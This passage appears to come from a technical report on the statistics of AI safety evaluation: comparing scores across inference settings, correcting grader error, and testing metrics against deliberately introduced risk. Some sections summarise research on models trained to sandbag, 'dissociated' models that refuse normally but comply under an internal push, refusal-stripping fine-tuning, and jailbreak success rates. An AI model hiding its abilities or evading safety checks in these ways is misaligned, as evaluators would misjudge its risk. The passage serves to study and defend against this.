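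The solution that Kübler and colleagues propose is to average the answers for each prompt under each setting and take the difference between the two averages. A permutation test then shows whether the overall difference could be due to chance. The computer reverses the sign of each prompt's difference at random, recalculates the overall average, and repeats this many times. If m is the number of repeats and k the number in which the average is at least as large as the real one, then

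p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

They applied this test to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using 24 answers to each question from a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. A rerun and a version that stored attention data in 8 bits showed no significant loss of accuracy. Cutting the model's context limit from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered its accuracy by 7.0 points, with the smallest p-value that 100,000 permutations can give.

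The method also suits benchmarks that disguise each request in several ways. If a tester rewrites 100 harmful requests in ten ways each, the 1,000 prompts are not independent, because a model that becomes willing to answer one version may also answer the other nine. The tester should average over the ten versions of each request and reverse the signs request by request. This makes the sample size 100, and the interval will usually be wider than the formula for 1,000 independent prompts would give.

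### Testing several settings at once

Changing one setting at a time can miss a fault that appears only when certain settings are combined, such as an engine that malfunctions on one type of GPU. A crossed design runs every prompt under every combination of settings. Three engines, two GPU types and two precisions make 12 conditions, so 1,000 prompts require 12,000 answers before any repeats.

The tester can then split the variation in the results into variance components, one for each source. With only engines varying, the variance of the average score is

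V(average) = V(prompt)/N + V(engine)/E + V(prompt × engine)/(N × E) + V(rerun)/(N × E × R),

where N is the number of prompts, E the number of engines and R the number of runs on each. V(prompt × engine) is the variation that arises because an engine affects some prompts more than others.

Adding prompts does not reduce V(engine)/E. Suppose that about 10% of answers are harmful, that engines' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that the last two terms are small enough to ignore. With 1,000 prompts on one engine, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Using 10,000 prompts lowers it to 1.0. Running the original 1,000 prompts on four engines lowers it to 1.1, with fewer than half as many answers. The variation between engines adds to the standard error when the claim is about engines in general. If the claim covers only the engines tested, their differences are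 results to report individually.

It is hard to guess which source of variance dominates, so a small pilot is worthwhile. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports one on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Three language models graded 141 stored answers from four other models. Differences in the graders' average severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The graders' temperature made almost no difference. Because the answers were already fixed, the pilot did not measure the effect of sampling from the models under test.

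Messing used the components to compare possible designs. Using three graders and three wordings of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. A full design with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. *Ask Which, Not How Good* similarly concludes that when graders favour particular systems, adding graders reduces the resulting error but adding test items does not.

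Estimates of how much scores vary across settings are imprecise when they're based on only a few settings. If five engines give an estimated standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 points, assuming the engines' effects follow a normal distribution. The tester can still report each engine's result, which doesn't depend on that estimate.

### Mixed models

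A mixed model estimates all the components together and copes with missing answers. For safe and unsafe labels, the usual form is

ln[p(i,j)/(1 − p(i,j))] = average + prompt(i) + engine(j) + pairing(i,j),

where p(i,j) is the probability that prompt i draws a harmful answer on engine j. The left side converts a probability into a number that can take any value, so the effects can add up without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The prompt and pairing terms are random effects, meaning that the model treats them as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. Engines can be random or fixed, depending on the claim.

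The US standards agency NIST recommends this approach as one option in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that the benchmark might have included. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, so its intervals are wider. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

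The same distinction applies to engines. If both of the company's servers are deterministic, the new engine certainly gave eight more harmful answers to those 1,000 prompts, and no interval is necessary. The interval from −0.2 to 1.8 points estimates the difference for other prompts of the same kind, which are what the company's users will send.

Mixed models also separate variation within questions from variation between them. In NIST's data, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results on any given question were more consistent in the table task, but varied more from one question to another. A safety benchmark would need more answers to each prompt if results varied within prompts, and more prompts if results varied between them.

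Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three capability benchmarks and found that mixed-effects models gave narrower valid intervals than simpler methods. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, some of which a tester can check. For two engines and a few hundred prompts, the paired test requires fewer assumptions and directly tests whether the score differs between the engines.

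### Many comparisons

Every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. If five engines truly match the baseline and the tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Holm's correction reduces this risk by ranking the p-values and applying a stricter threshold to the smallest ones. The smallest of five has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

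A company that uses equivalence tests to claim "the score is the same on all five engines" needs all five to pass. It doesn't need to correct for running five tests, because an engine that really differs by more than the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all five will pass only 33% of the time, so the company needs more prompts. If it instead plans to list whichever engines pass, it should correct for the number tested, as *NOLLI* did for its 12 models.

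A benchmark with several hazard categories raises the same problem. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from different tasks. Pooling all the flips works best when a change affects every category about equally. Taking the category with the largest standardised drop works best when only one is affected, for instance if a new engine weakens only refusals about weapons. Combining the separate p-values with Fisher's method falls between the two. They flag a model if any of the three methods gives a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. A tester who knows which category matters most can avoid this increase by specifying that category and the method in advance.

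### When harmful answers are rare

Safe models produce few harmful answers and therefore few flips, which can make the usual formulas misleading. If four prompts flip and all four become unsafe, the exact one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the test can't reach the 5% level however bad the change is. The mid-p version gives 0.03, as does the exact test when five prompts flip and all become unsafe.

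If no labels flip, the standard error formula gives zero, so the interval has no width and the score would pass at any margin. The correct calculation uses the largest flip rate that could plausibly have produced no flips. With 264 prompts and no flips, the 95% upper limit in each direction is 1.1%, so the tester can claim equivalence within 1.2 points but not within 1 point. With 1,000 prompts and no flips, the limit is 0.3%.

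A margin in percentage points can also allow a large relative increase in harm. If a model's harmful rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the change is within a margin of one point, but users get three times as many harmful answers. For rare and serious harms, the tester should set the margin as a ratio, such as no more than 1.5 times the baseline rate. Showing that the rate stays within that margin will usually take many thousands of answers.

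## Testing whether a score detects a known change in risk

A metric can pass every equivalence test because its score never changes. A tester can rule this out with a known-effect test, which deliberately makes the model more or less dangerous and checks whether the score changes accordingly.

Other fields have long used tests of this kind. A laboratory that tests patients for a virus also runs a positive control, a sample known to contain the virus. If the control comes back negative, the laboratory discards the patients' results. Psychologists test a depression questionnaire's known-groups validity by checking whether it gives higher scores to people diagnosed with depression than to people without it. Chemists use spike-and-recovery, which also checks the size of the response. If an analyst measures 4 micrograms of lead per litre in a water sample, adds another 10 micrograms per litre,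 and then measures 12.5, the method has recovered 8.5 of the added 10, or 85%.

A safety score should move in the right direction when risk changes, and move further when the change is larger. To check this, the tester makes several changes of increasing size and plots the score against their size, which gives what pharmacologists call a dose-response curve. The tester also needs the detection limit, which is the minimum detectable effect when the starting rate is zero.

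### Ways to change risk on purpose

The table lists five reference changes. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.

| Reference change | What the tester knows | What a correct response proves | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix unsafe answers into a safe set at fixed rates | The exact share of unsafe answers | The grader and the averaging work | Whether the prompts would draw such answers from a model |
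| Fine-tune copies of a model on increasing amounts of harmful material | The amount of harmful training | The prompts and grader together register a loss of refusals | How much real risk each step adds |
| Compare checkpoints from before and after safety training | The expected direction | The score responds to a change that developers really make | Whether the size of the response is right |
| Switch a safeguard on and off | Which requests the safeguard blocks | A service's score reflects its safeguard | Changes in the weights |
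| Train a model to underperform | What the model could do before | Whether deliberate failure fools a capability score | Whether the model still has the ability |

Safeguards are easy to test because they usually keep a log. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 200 requests with its content filter off, and the log shows that the filter blocks 40 of those 60. Turning the filter on should then lower the attack success rate from 30% to 10%. If the rate falls only to 25%, some requests may be bypassing the filter, or the grader may be mistaking the filter's message for an answer.

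Models trained to underperform are harder to use. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) trained models to do badly on hard security vulnerabilities but not on easy ones. Many of the models learned to do this, but none fully retained the ability to describe the hard ones accurately, partly because the original model couldn't find them reliably either and partly because the grader was strict. If training has destroyed an ability, a low capability score is correct. The tester therefore has to show that the ability is still there, for instance by training the model to perform normally when the prompt contains a password.

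### Mixing unsafe answers into a safe set

Only the mixing test gives the tester an exact amount of harm to look for. Suppose people have judged 1,000 answers safe. The tester replaces 10 of them, then 50, with answers that people have judged unsafe, and grades each version of the set. The grader catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones.

| True unsafe rate | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Reported rate |
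|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 9 | 19.8 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 6.4% |

The score moves in the right direction and rises with the dose, but by too little. The formula for expected scores that Chouldechova and colleagues use shows why. With TPR as the grader's catch rate and FPR as its false-flag rate, it becomes

reported = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true.

Here TPR − FPR is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so when the true rate of unsafe answers rises by one percentage point, the flagged rate rises by 0.88 points. Chemists would call this a recovery of 88%. Each additional unsafe answer has a 90% chance of being flagged, but it replaces a safe answer that had a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged.

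Ratios are distorted much more than differences. A fivefold rise in the true rate, from 1% to 5%, appears as a 2.2-fold rise in the reported rate. If the true rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, the reported rate goes from 2.09% to 2.26%, which most readers would take for no change.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true = (reported − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

A reported rate of 6.4% gives 4.4/0.88, or 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form used here, for estimating how often a model fails.

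False flags also limit how low an unsafe rate the score can detect. If all 1,000 answers are safe, the grader flags 20 on average and has about a 3% chance of flagging 29 or more. If a tester treats 29 or more flags as an alarm, the true unsafe rate must be at least about 1.5% for the alarm to have an 80% chance of going off. For a set of 264 answers, the size of the MLCommons benchmark, this detection limit is about 3%. Correcting the score doesn't lower the limit, because dividing by 0.88 enlarges the noise and the signal by the same factor.

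### When the correction fails

These calculations treat the grader's error rates as known, but the tester has to estimate them from human-labelled answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, and a small set gives a poor estimate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, a classifier caught 61 of 70 positive cases and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative ones, or 3.2%. The formula gives a rate below zero when the reported rate is under 3.2%, so the researchers replaced such results with zero. But 3 in 94 is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. At the upper end, a reported rate of 8% could consist entirely of false flags. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers resampled the error rates as well as the papers when they calculated their intervals.

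The labelled answers also have to resemble the ones the grader will score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample can mislead if the grader does worse on high-risk or widely seen content. A safety tester who mixes in only blatant examples, such as complete instructions for a crime, will overestimate how much the grader catches. The mixture should also include answers that begin with a warning and then help, or that give only part of what the user asked for.

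A more serious problem arises when the grader's error rates differ between the two models being compared. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 5% and the grader reports 6.4%. Retraining then raises the true rate to 7% and changes the model's style, so that the grader now catches only 60% of its unsafe answers. The reported rate falls to 6.1%. If the tester corrects for grader error using the old error rates, the corrected figure falls from 5% to 4.6%, so the model appears safer even though its true unsafe rate rose by two points.

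Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models graded exam answers written by two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each grader's quality as TPR − FPR, with "correct" as the label to detect, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. In mathematics, the better grader scored 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's. In biology, the same grader scored 0.18 and 0.53. Applying one model's error rates to both produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, a mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate most when the grader is weak.

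The exam questions were not about safety, but the same arithmetic applies. A tester who has altered a model should therefore repeat the mixing test with safe and unsafe answers written by the altered model. This requires more labelling, but otherwise the tester can't tell whether the grader's errors have changed.

### Floors and ceilings

A score at either end of its range can't move any further in that direction. If a model refuses all 264 requests, further safety training can't improve its score, and a small amount of harmful training may not change it either.

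A score can sit at its floor because the grader misses faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a grader that caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of fault and flagged nothing in one batch. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. If a grader has a 20% chance of catching each unsafe answer and never raises a false alarm, a batch with ten unsafe answers will get no flags about 11% of the time.

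A floor can also come from the prompts, which may be so blatant that even a weakened model refuses them. The tester can use two reference changes together to distinguish these cases. If the grader catches unsafe answers that the tester has mixed in, it is working. If the score still stays at zero after harmful fine-tuning, either the prompts are too easy to refuse or the fine-tuning had no effect. Reading the model's answers to some requests that are harder to refuse will usually show which.

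Ceilings have the same two causes, the grader and the prompts. The grader in the mixing example can't report more than 90% even if every answer is unsafe. Its two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 16.7%, so its score is too high below that rate and too low above it. The prompts cause a ceiling when a model already complies with 95% of them, because compliance can then rise by only 5 percentage points. For a dose-response curve, the tester should include prompts of varied difficulty, so that the model's answers to some of them can still change at every dose.

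### Fine-tuning as a dose

One way to build the curve is to fine-tune copies of a model on data with increasing shares of harmful examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a similar experiment with harmless data, which earlier studies had found can also weaken refusals. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples, none about safety. They trained for five epochs (complete passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint after each. They repeated every run with five random seeds and produced 150 checkpoints in all, including those from a control experiment.

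The metric was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, as labelled by another small language model. It moved in the expected direction, rising substantially after fine-tuning for both models on both datasets. The effect of more epochs was less clear, because the share sometimes kept rising and sometimes levelled off. Fraser and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one epoch and five, and another in which it generally rose. The number of epochs is therefore a doubtful measure of how much risk the tester has added.

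Fine-tuning also generally made scores vary more when Fraser and colleagues tested the same checkpoint five times at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between training runs added further variation. In the most extreme case, Llama scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the seed.

That spread makes small steps in a dose-response curve hard to detect. If five runs typically span nine points, their standard deviation is about four. A tester would then need more than 20 trained copies at each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point step between two doses. As with differences between engines, adding prompts wouldn't help much. Most of the spreads in the study were smaller, but a tester who trains only one copy per dose can't measure the spread.

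In the control experiment, Llama wrote its own answers to the questions in both datasets, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers. The training process was the same, but the content was no longer new to the model, and harmfulness was much lower than after training on the human answers. The new content, rather than the training process, was therefore the main cause of the lost refusals. Any known-effect test that uses fine-tuning should include a control like this, because otherwise the score may reflect side effects of training.

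Fraser and colleagues got the opposite result when they used the same approach on a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service, its share of harmful responses fell below the original model's. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. A tester who can't see what the host does to a model doesn't know how it was changed, so a falling score isn't evidence that the metric has failed.

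### Damaged text that looks like harm

Some of the increase in measured harm after fine-tuning may come from grading errors. When asked for insults to use against a relative over politics, one of the fine-tuned Llama models replied with an irrelevant sentence about the economy. The grader counted this as fulfilling the request, but a separate tool for detecting abusive language gave the reply only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

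Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied this problem in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* by altering models while they were running. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find the features most closely aligned with refusal. They then switched off increasing numbers of these features and sent the model harmful requests that it had previously refused. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if the grader, Llama Guard, classified it as unsafe and it passed an automatic coherence check based on length, variety of words, the share of letters and repeated phrases. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

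| Features switched off | Unsafe and coherent answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 800 | 15.2% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 21.9% | 100% |
| 3,200 | 9.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,600 chosen at random | 1.5% | 99.2% |

The curve rises and then falls because the largest dose broke the model. One person read 30 of the answers from that dose that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe and the coherence check had marked incoherent. All 30 were degenerate text with no usable help. Of 30 answers from the 1,600-feature setting that were labelled both unsafe and coherent, 25 were actually harmful. Without the coherence check, a tester would have counted the broken text as extra harm.

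The check isn't enough on its own. With 1,600 features switched off in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, Llama Guard flagged 47.7% of answers as harmful even after the check had removed incoherent text. A second grader, which judges whether an answer carries out the harmful request, classified only 0.8% as harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts from the same source, the two graders gave much closer rates of 35.5% and 34.7%, so the prompts don't explain the gap on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2-2B also lost much of its mathematical ability, which suggests that switching off the features damaged the model more than it made it dangerous.

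If a tester used that damaged model as the "more dangerous" reference, a metric based on Llama Guard would easily pass the known-effect test and one based on the second grader would fail, so the test would favor the worse metric. Before using an altered model as a reference, the tester has to confirm that it is more dangerous by reading a sample of its answers and checking that it can still do ordinary tasks.

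### A riskier model with the same score

The opposite error is to miss a real change because it doesn't show in the answers to the test prompts. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models to produce this error. They trained three small open models to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use, but to comply when someone adds a small, fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity at one middle layer. They call these models "dissociated".

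The researchers compared each altered model with its original using static tests and interventions. Static tests only sent the models requests or read their internal activity, while interventions changed something inside the models. One intervention searched for a small internal push that would make the model comply, without knowing which push the training had used. Another steered the model in the harmful direction at the trained layer, and a third fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Each table cell gives the original model's result, then the altered model's.

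| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests (static) | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Harmful answers after a searched-for internal push | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful answers after steering | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Average fine-tuning steps to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The altered Qwen looked safer than the original on the static score. Standard jailbreaks didn't expose the change either, since the altered Llama complied more often than its original and the altered Gemma less often. A classifier trained to recognise compliance from internal activity classified the altered models the same way as the originals. Random perturbations of the same size produced harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts, so the altered models weren't simply fragile.

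Steering is the weakest evidence in the table, because the researchers had trained the models to comply under exactly that kind of push. The search is better evidence because it had to find its own push. The fine-tuning result also held on harmful examples that the researchers had not used to build the models. They first measured compliance after five steps, so the altered models may have started complying sooner.

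Whether the static tests failed depends on which deployment the score is meant to cover. If a company keeps the weights to itself and filters requests, its users can't tamper with a middle layer, and an unchanged score may be right. If anyone can download the model, an attacker can tamper with it, and the static score has missed a large rise in risk. An attack that adds text to the prompt also worked better on the altered Llama, drawing harmful answers to 52% of 25 requests, compared with 16% on the original. It typically found a working prompt after 21 steps instead of 166. That attack uses the weights to choose its text, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompting alone would be enough.

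They present the models as proof that such a gap can exist, but their survey of released models gives little sign that it is common. Of four released models with safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B responded clearly to steering. It gave harmful answers to 16 of 60 prompts when steered, compared with 8 for a random push. The altered models are most useful to testers as a reference change. A metric meant to support the release of weights should score the altered models worse than the originals, and a plain refusal rate doesn't do this.

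### Do artificial changes resemble real ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that a metric that detects a change made in a laboratory may still miss changes that happen in practice. Real models become riskier through new abilities, new tools or ordinary retraining rather than through a deliberately added fault.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives evidence that the method used to make the change matters. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour so that they can study it or test tools on it. In one comparison, two model organisms both showed the trained behaviour about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. Across 19 models with harmless quirks, a simple tool for reading a model's internal activity found the quirk more easily in models that had kept more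 of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool depending on how they trained the models. The study concerns tools for looking inside models, not safety scores, but the results from Gemma-2-2B show that damage to a model can also mislead graders.

One reply is to make better artificial changes. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an altered model shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities and otherwise writes like the original. They also recommend merging the altered weights with the original ones:

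merged weights = (1 − q) × original + q × altered,

where q runs from 0 to 1. They use merging to undo side damage, but a tester could also use q as a dose. Scoring the merged models at q = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would give a dose-response curve from a single training run, which removes the differences between runs that Fraser and colleagues found. Harm may not rise evenly with q, so people would still have to label a sample of answers at each step. And a model that closely resembles its original may still not resemble the next model that becomes dangerous by accident.

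Researchers can also use differences that already exist between released models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models' scores on agent safety benchmarks with how often they complied with harmful requests under jailbreaks, measured with a different harness and scoring method. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, had the strongest association with jailbreak compliance. Two models lacked results, and the estimated association stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever values the researchers assigned to them. For one plausible pair of values, however, the interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero. Two other benchmarks had no significant association with jailbreak compliance.

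Even a strong association wouldn't show that either measure tracks real harm. A developer who trains models against public benchmarks could improve both scores without making the models safer for the people who use them.

### The shortage of ground truth

To settle this, testers would need ground truth, an independent record of how much harm each AI model has caused. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why so little exists. The paper discusses risk models, which use safety scores among their inputs and estimate the chance and size of harm by tracing the steps that lead to it. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models try to anticipate haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Records of smaller incidents are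 incomplete, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't note whether an attacker used AI.

One partial substitute the workshop suggested is sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to a risk model to find out how much the result depends on it. If the estimated damage from AI-assisted hacking barely changes when the attack success rate goes from 5% to 15%, a one-point error in the score matters little for that estimate. If the estimate doubles, the score needs much closer checking. But the analysis shows only which errors would matter, and a risk model can give stable results and still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues accept that such checks can't guarantee that a model represents real risk.

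They also propose testing one part of a risk model at a time, using experiments such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model. These studies measure something closer to real harm than any test on an altered model does. If novices with the model complete far more of a hacking challenge than novices without it, the tester has measured a change in what people can do, and can check whether the dangerous-capability score ranks models in the same order as how much they help people.

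An uplift study still covers only a few steps on the way to harm. A novice who completes a hacking challenge has not attacked a defended company, and the result does not measure how many people would try or how the company would respond. Jackson and colleagues also expect AI to become part of so much ordinary work that records of attacks carried out without it will be hard to find, which may leave experiments with recruited participants as the only way to measure how much difference a model makes.

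## Accepting a metric, reporting its settings and retesting

An equivalence test shows how far a score moves when risk hasn't changed, and a known-effect test shows how far it moves when risk has. A tester needs both numbers to decide whether to use a metric. Suppose a tester runs three metrics on the same model under the same nuisance settings. The tester then fine-tunes a copy until human readers find that its true rate of harmful answers has risen by 10 percentage points, and scores the copy with all three metrics. The table gives the results in points.

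| Metric | Largest shift across settings | Shift under the known change | Ratio | Rise in true harm that the setting shift could imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.25 |

B is the steadiest across settings, but its scores barely change when the model becomes much more dangerous. Steadiness alone is easy to achieve. For example, dividing all of A's scores by six would cut its largest shift between settings to 0.5 points, the same as B's, without making A any better at detecting risk.

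The last column converts each metric's shift between servers into the rise in true harm that would produce it, assuming that each score rises in proportion to harm. C rises by 0.8 points for each point of true harm, so a one-point shift between servers looks like a 1.25-point rise in harm. B rises by only 0.06 points, so its half-point shift looks like an 8.3-point rise.

Metric C is the most useful because a tester can tell whether the server alone explains a change in score. Suppose a company retrains its model and changes its server in the same week. On metric C, the server change alone moves the score by at most 1 point, while the server change plus retraining as harmful as the known change would move it by 7 to 9 points. On metric A, the server change alone moves the score by up to 3 points and both changes together would move it by 1 to 7, so a rise of 2 points could come from the server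 alone or from both. If the effects simply add up, these ranges separate only when the ratio of the known change's effect to the largest server effect is above 2.

If a company can run both versions of the model on one server, doing so removes the setting shift from the comparison. Metric A is then usable, although it still needs more prompts than metric C to detect the same change in risk.

### Uncertainty and the detection limit

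Both numbers in the ratio are estimates. If C's figures come from 1,000 prompts, and 4% of labels flip between settings and 10% flip under the known change, the standard errors are about 0.6 and 1.0 points. The true setting shift could then be as large as 2.0 points and the true response as small as 6.4, for a ratio of about 3 instead of 8. C still passes the test of separating the two causes, but by much less than the table suggests.

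The largest of several shifts also tends to be an overestimate, because the tester has picked the most extreme result. At this sample size, the largest shift across ten settings with no effect would typically be about one point by chance, so all of C's setting shift could be noise. A metric tested on two settings will usually look steadier than one tested on ten, so testers should compare metrics only on the same list of settings.

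A metric can also have a high ratio and still respond too weakly to be useful. A metric that moves 0.01 points across settings and 0.2 points under the known change has a ratio of 20, better than C's. But with 2% of labels flipping, a tester would need about 31,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point change. Detecting C's 8-point change takes about 100 prompts, even with 10% of labels flipping.

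The tester should therefore accept a metric for a particular claim only if changing the settings shifts it by no more than the equivalence margin, it responds clearly to the known change, and it can detect the smallest change in risk that would alter the decision. C can't support a decision that depends on a one-point rise in harm if the server may have changed too, but it could if the server is fixed and there are enough prompts.

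### Repairing a metric without dulling it

A metric that fails may be repairable, but the right repair depends on the cause. Taking more samples shrinks a shift caused by chance but not one caused by an extra start token. Batch-invariant kernels remove only the shifts caused by batching, and results obtained with them apply to a service only if the service uses them too.

A better grader can help a metric both ignore settings and detect real changes in risk. If a grader catches 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the score rises by 0.5 points for each one-point rise in the true rate of harmful answers. Catching 90% and wrongly flagging 2% raises that to 0.88 points. But real differences between servers' answers also affect the score more, by the same factor, so the ratio of risk signal to setting shift improves only to the extent that grading errors caused the shift.

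New prompts involve a similar trade-off. At temperature 1, a small change in the logits shifts the rate of harmful answers about 13 times as much for a prompt that draws them half of the time as for one that draws them 2% of the time. Both harmful retraining and a new engine can cause such a change, so borderline prompts make a metric more responsive to both. Prompts that the model always refuses keep the metric steady when the engine changes, but also make it insensitive to harmful retraining.

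This makes it dangerous to tune a metric for steadiness alone. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are borderline and cause all the flips between servers. Harmful fine-tuning produces 80 more harmful answers, 60 of them on borderline prompts, so the score rises by 8 points. If the tester deletes the borderline prompts to stop the flips, the setting shift falls to zero, but the same fine-tuning adds only 20 harmful answers out of 900, or 2.2 points. The ratio of the fine-tuning effect to the setting shift becomes infinite, even though the metric's response to the fine-tuning has fallen by nearly three quarters.

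Testers can guard against this by repeating the known-effect test after every repair and keeping some data out of the tuning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tuning on the data used for final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's capabilities. It suggests using 70% to 80% of items for tuning and the rest for the final score, with a few more for early exploration.

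Those shares are a rule of thumb, and they would leave a 1,000-prompt safety benchmark with 200 to 300 prompts for the final test. Showing equivalence within two points at a 4% flip rate takes about 860 prompts, so a safety tester should choose the size of the final set first. It also makes sense to hold back one engine and one reference change for that test, since a metric can overfit to the settings used to repair it.

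### Setting a release threshold

Suppose a company will release a model only if its attack success rate is below 5%. The average across the company's servers is 4.5%, and the rates on individual servers range from 4.0% to 5.0%. The model meets the requirement if the company uses the average, but not if it uses the highest server's rate.

| Rule | Comparison | Decision | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
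| Use the average | 4.5% against 5% | Release | Users of the worst server get a rate at the limit |
| Use the worst server | 5.0% against 5% | Hold | A server that handles little traffic can block the release |
| Subtract the full range from the limit | 4.5% against 4% | Hold | Too strict if the tests already included the worst server |
| Serve only on the best server | 4.0% against 5% | Release on that server | The company has to retest before moving any traffic |

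The company should use the average across servers, weighted by traffic, if users can't choose their server, and the worst server's result if they can. Subtracting the full range makes sense when the 4.5% comes from a single server that might have the lowest result, because the others could then reach 5.5%. The company can't restrict the model to one server once anyone can download the weights.

Sampling error adds to all of these figures. With 1,000 prompts and a measured rate of 4.5%, the true rate could be as high as 5.7%, at one-sided 95% confidence. About 5,100 prompts would bring that upper bound down to 5%. More prompts won't help if the company has to meet the limit on its worst server and that server's true rate is 5.0%.

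Releasing a model that is over the limit and delaying one that is under it can both expose users to more harmful answers. Suppose users send 100,000 harmful requests a month. If the company releases a model with a true rate of 6%, users get 6,000 harmful answers a month, when the limit allows fewer than 5,000. If it delays a model with a true rate of 4.5% and keeps serving an older one with a rate of 7%, users get 2,500 more harmful answers a month than the new model would have given them.

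The company can weigh these errors by holding the release when

P(over the limit) > cost of wrongful delay / (cost of wrongful delay + cost of wrongful release).

If the servers' true rates are spread evenly across the range and the measurement used 1,000 prompts, a randomly chosen server has roughly a one-in-four chance of having a true rate over 5%. If a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful delay, the cut-off is 33% and the company should release the model. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20% and the company should wait. Wrongly publishing weights should usually count as much worse than wrongly releasing a model on a server, because the company can switch off the server but can't recall the weights.

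The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers who sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, possible failures of safeguards, and capability gains after the test. The code gives no formula, so developers have to choose the margin's size and justify it. Variation between servers is clearly part of the uncertainty in the assessment, and a margin based on measurements of it is easier to justify than an arbitrary round number.

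### What official guidance asks for

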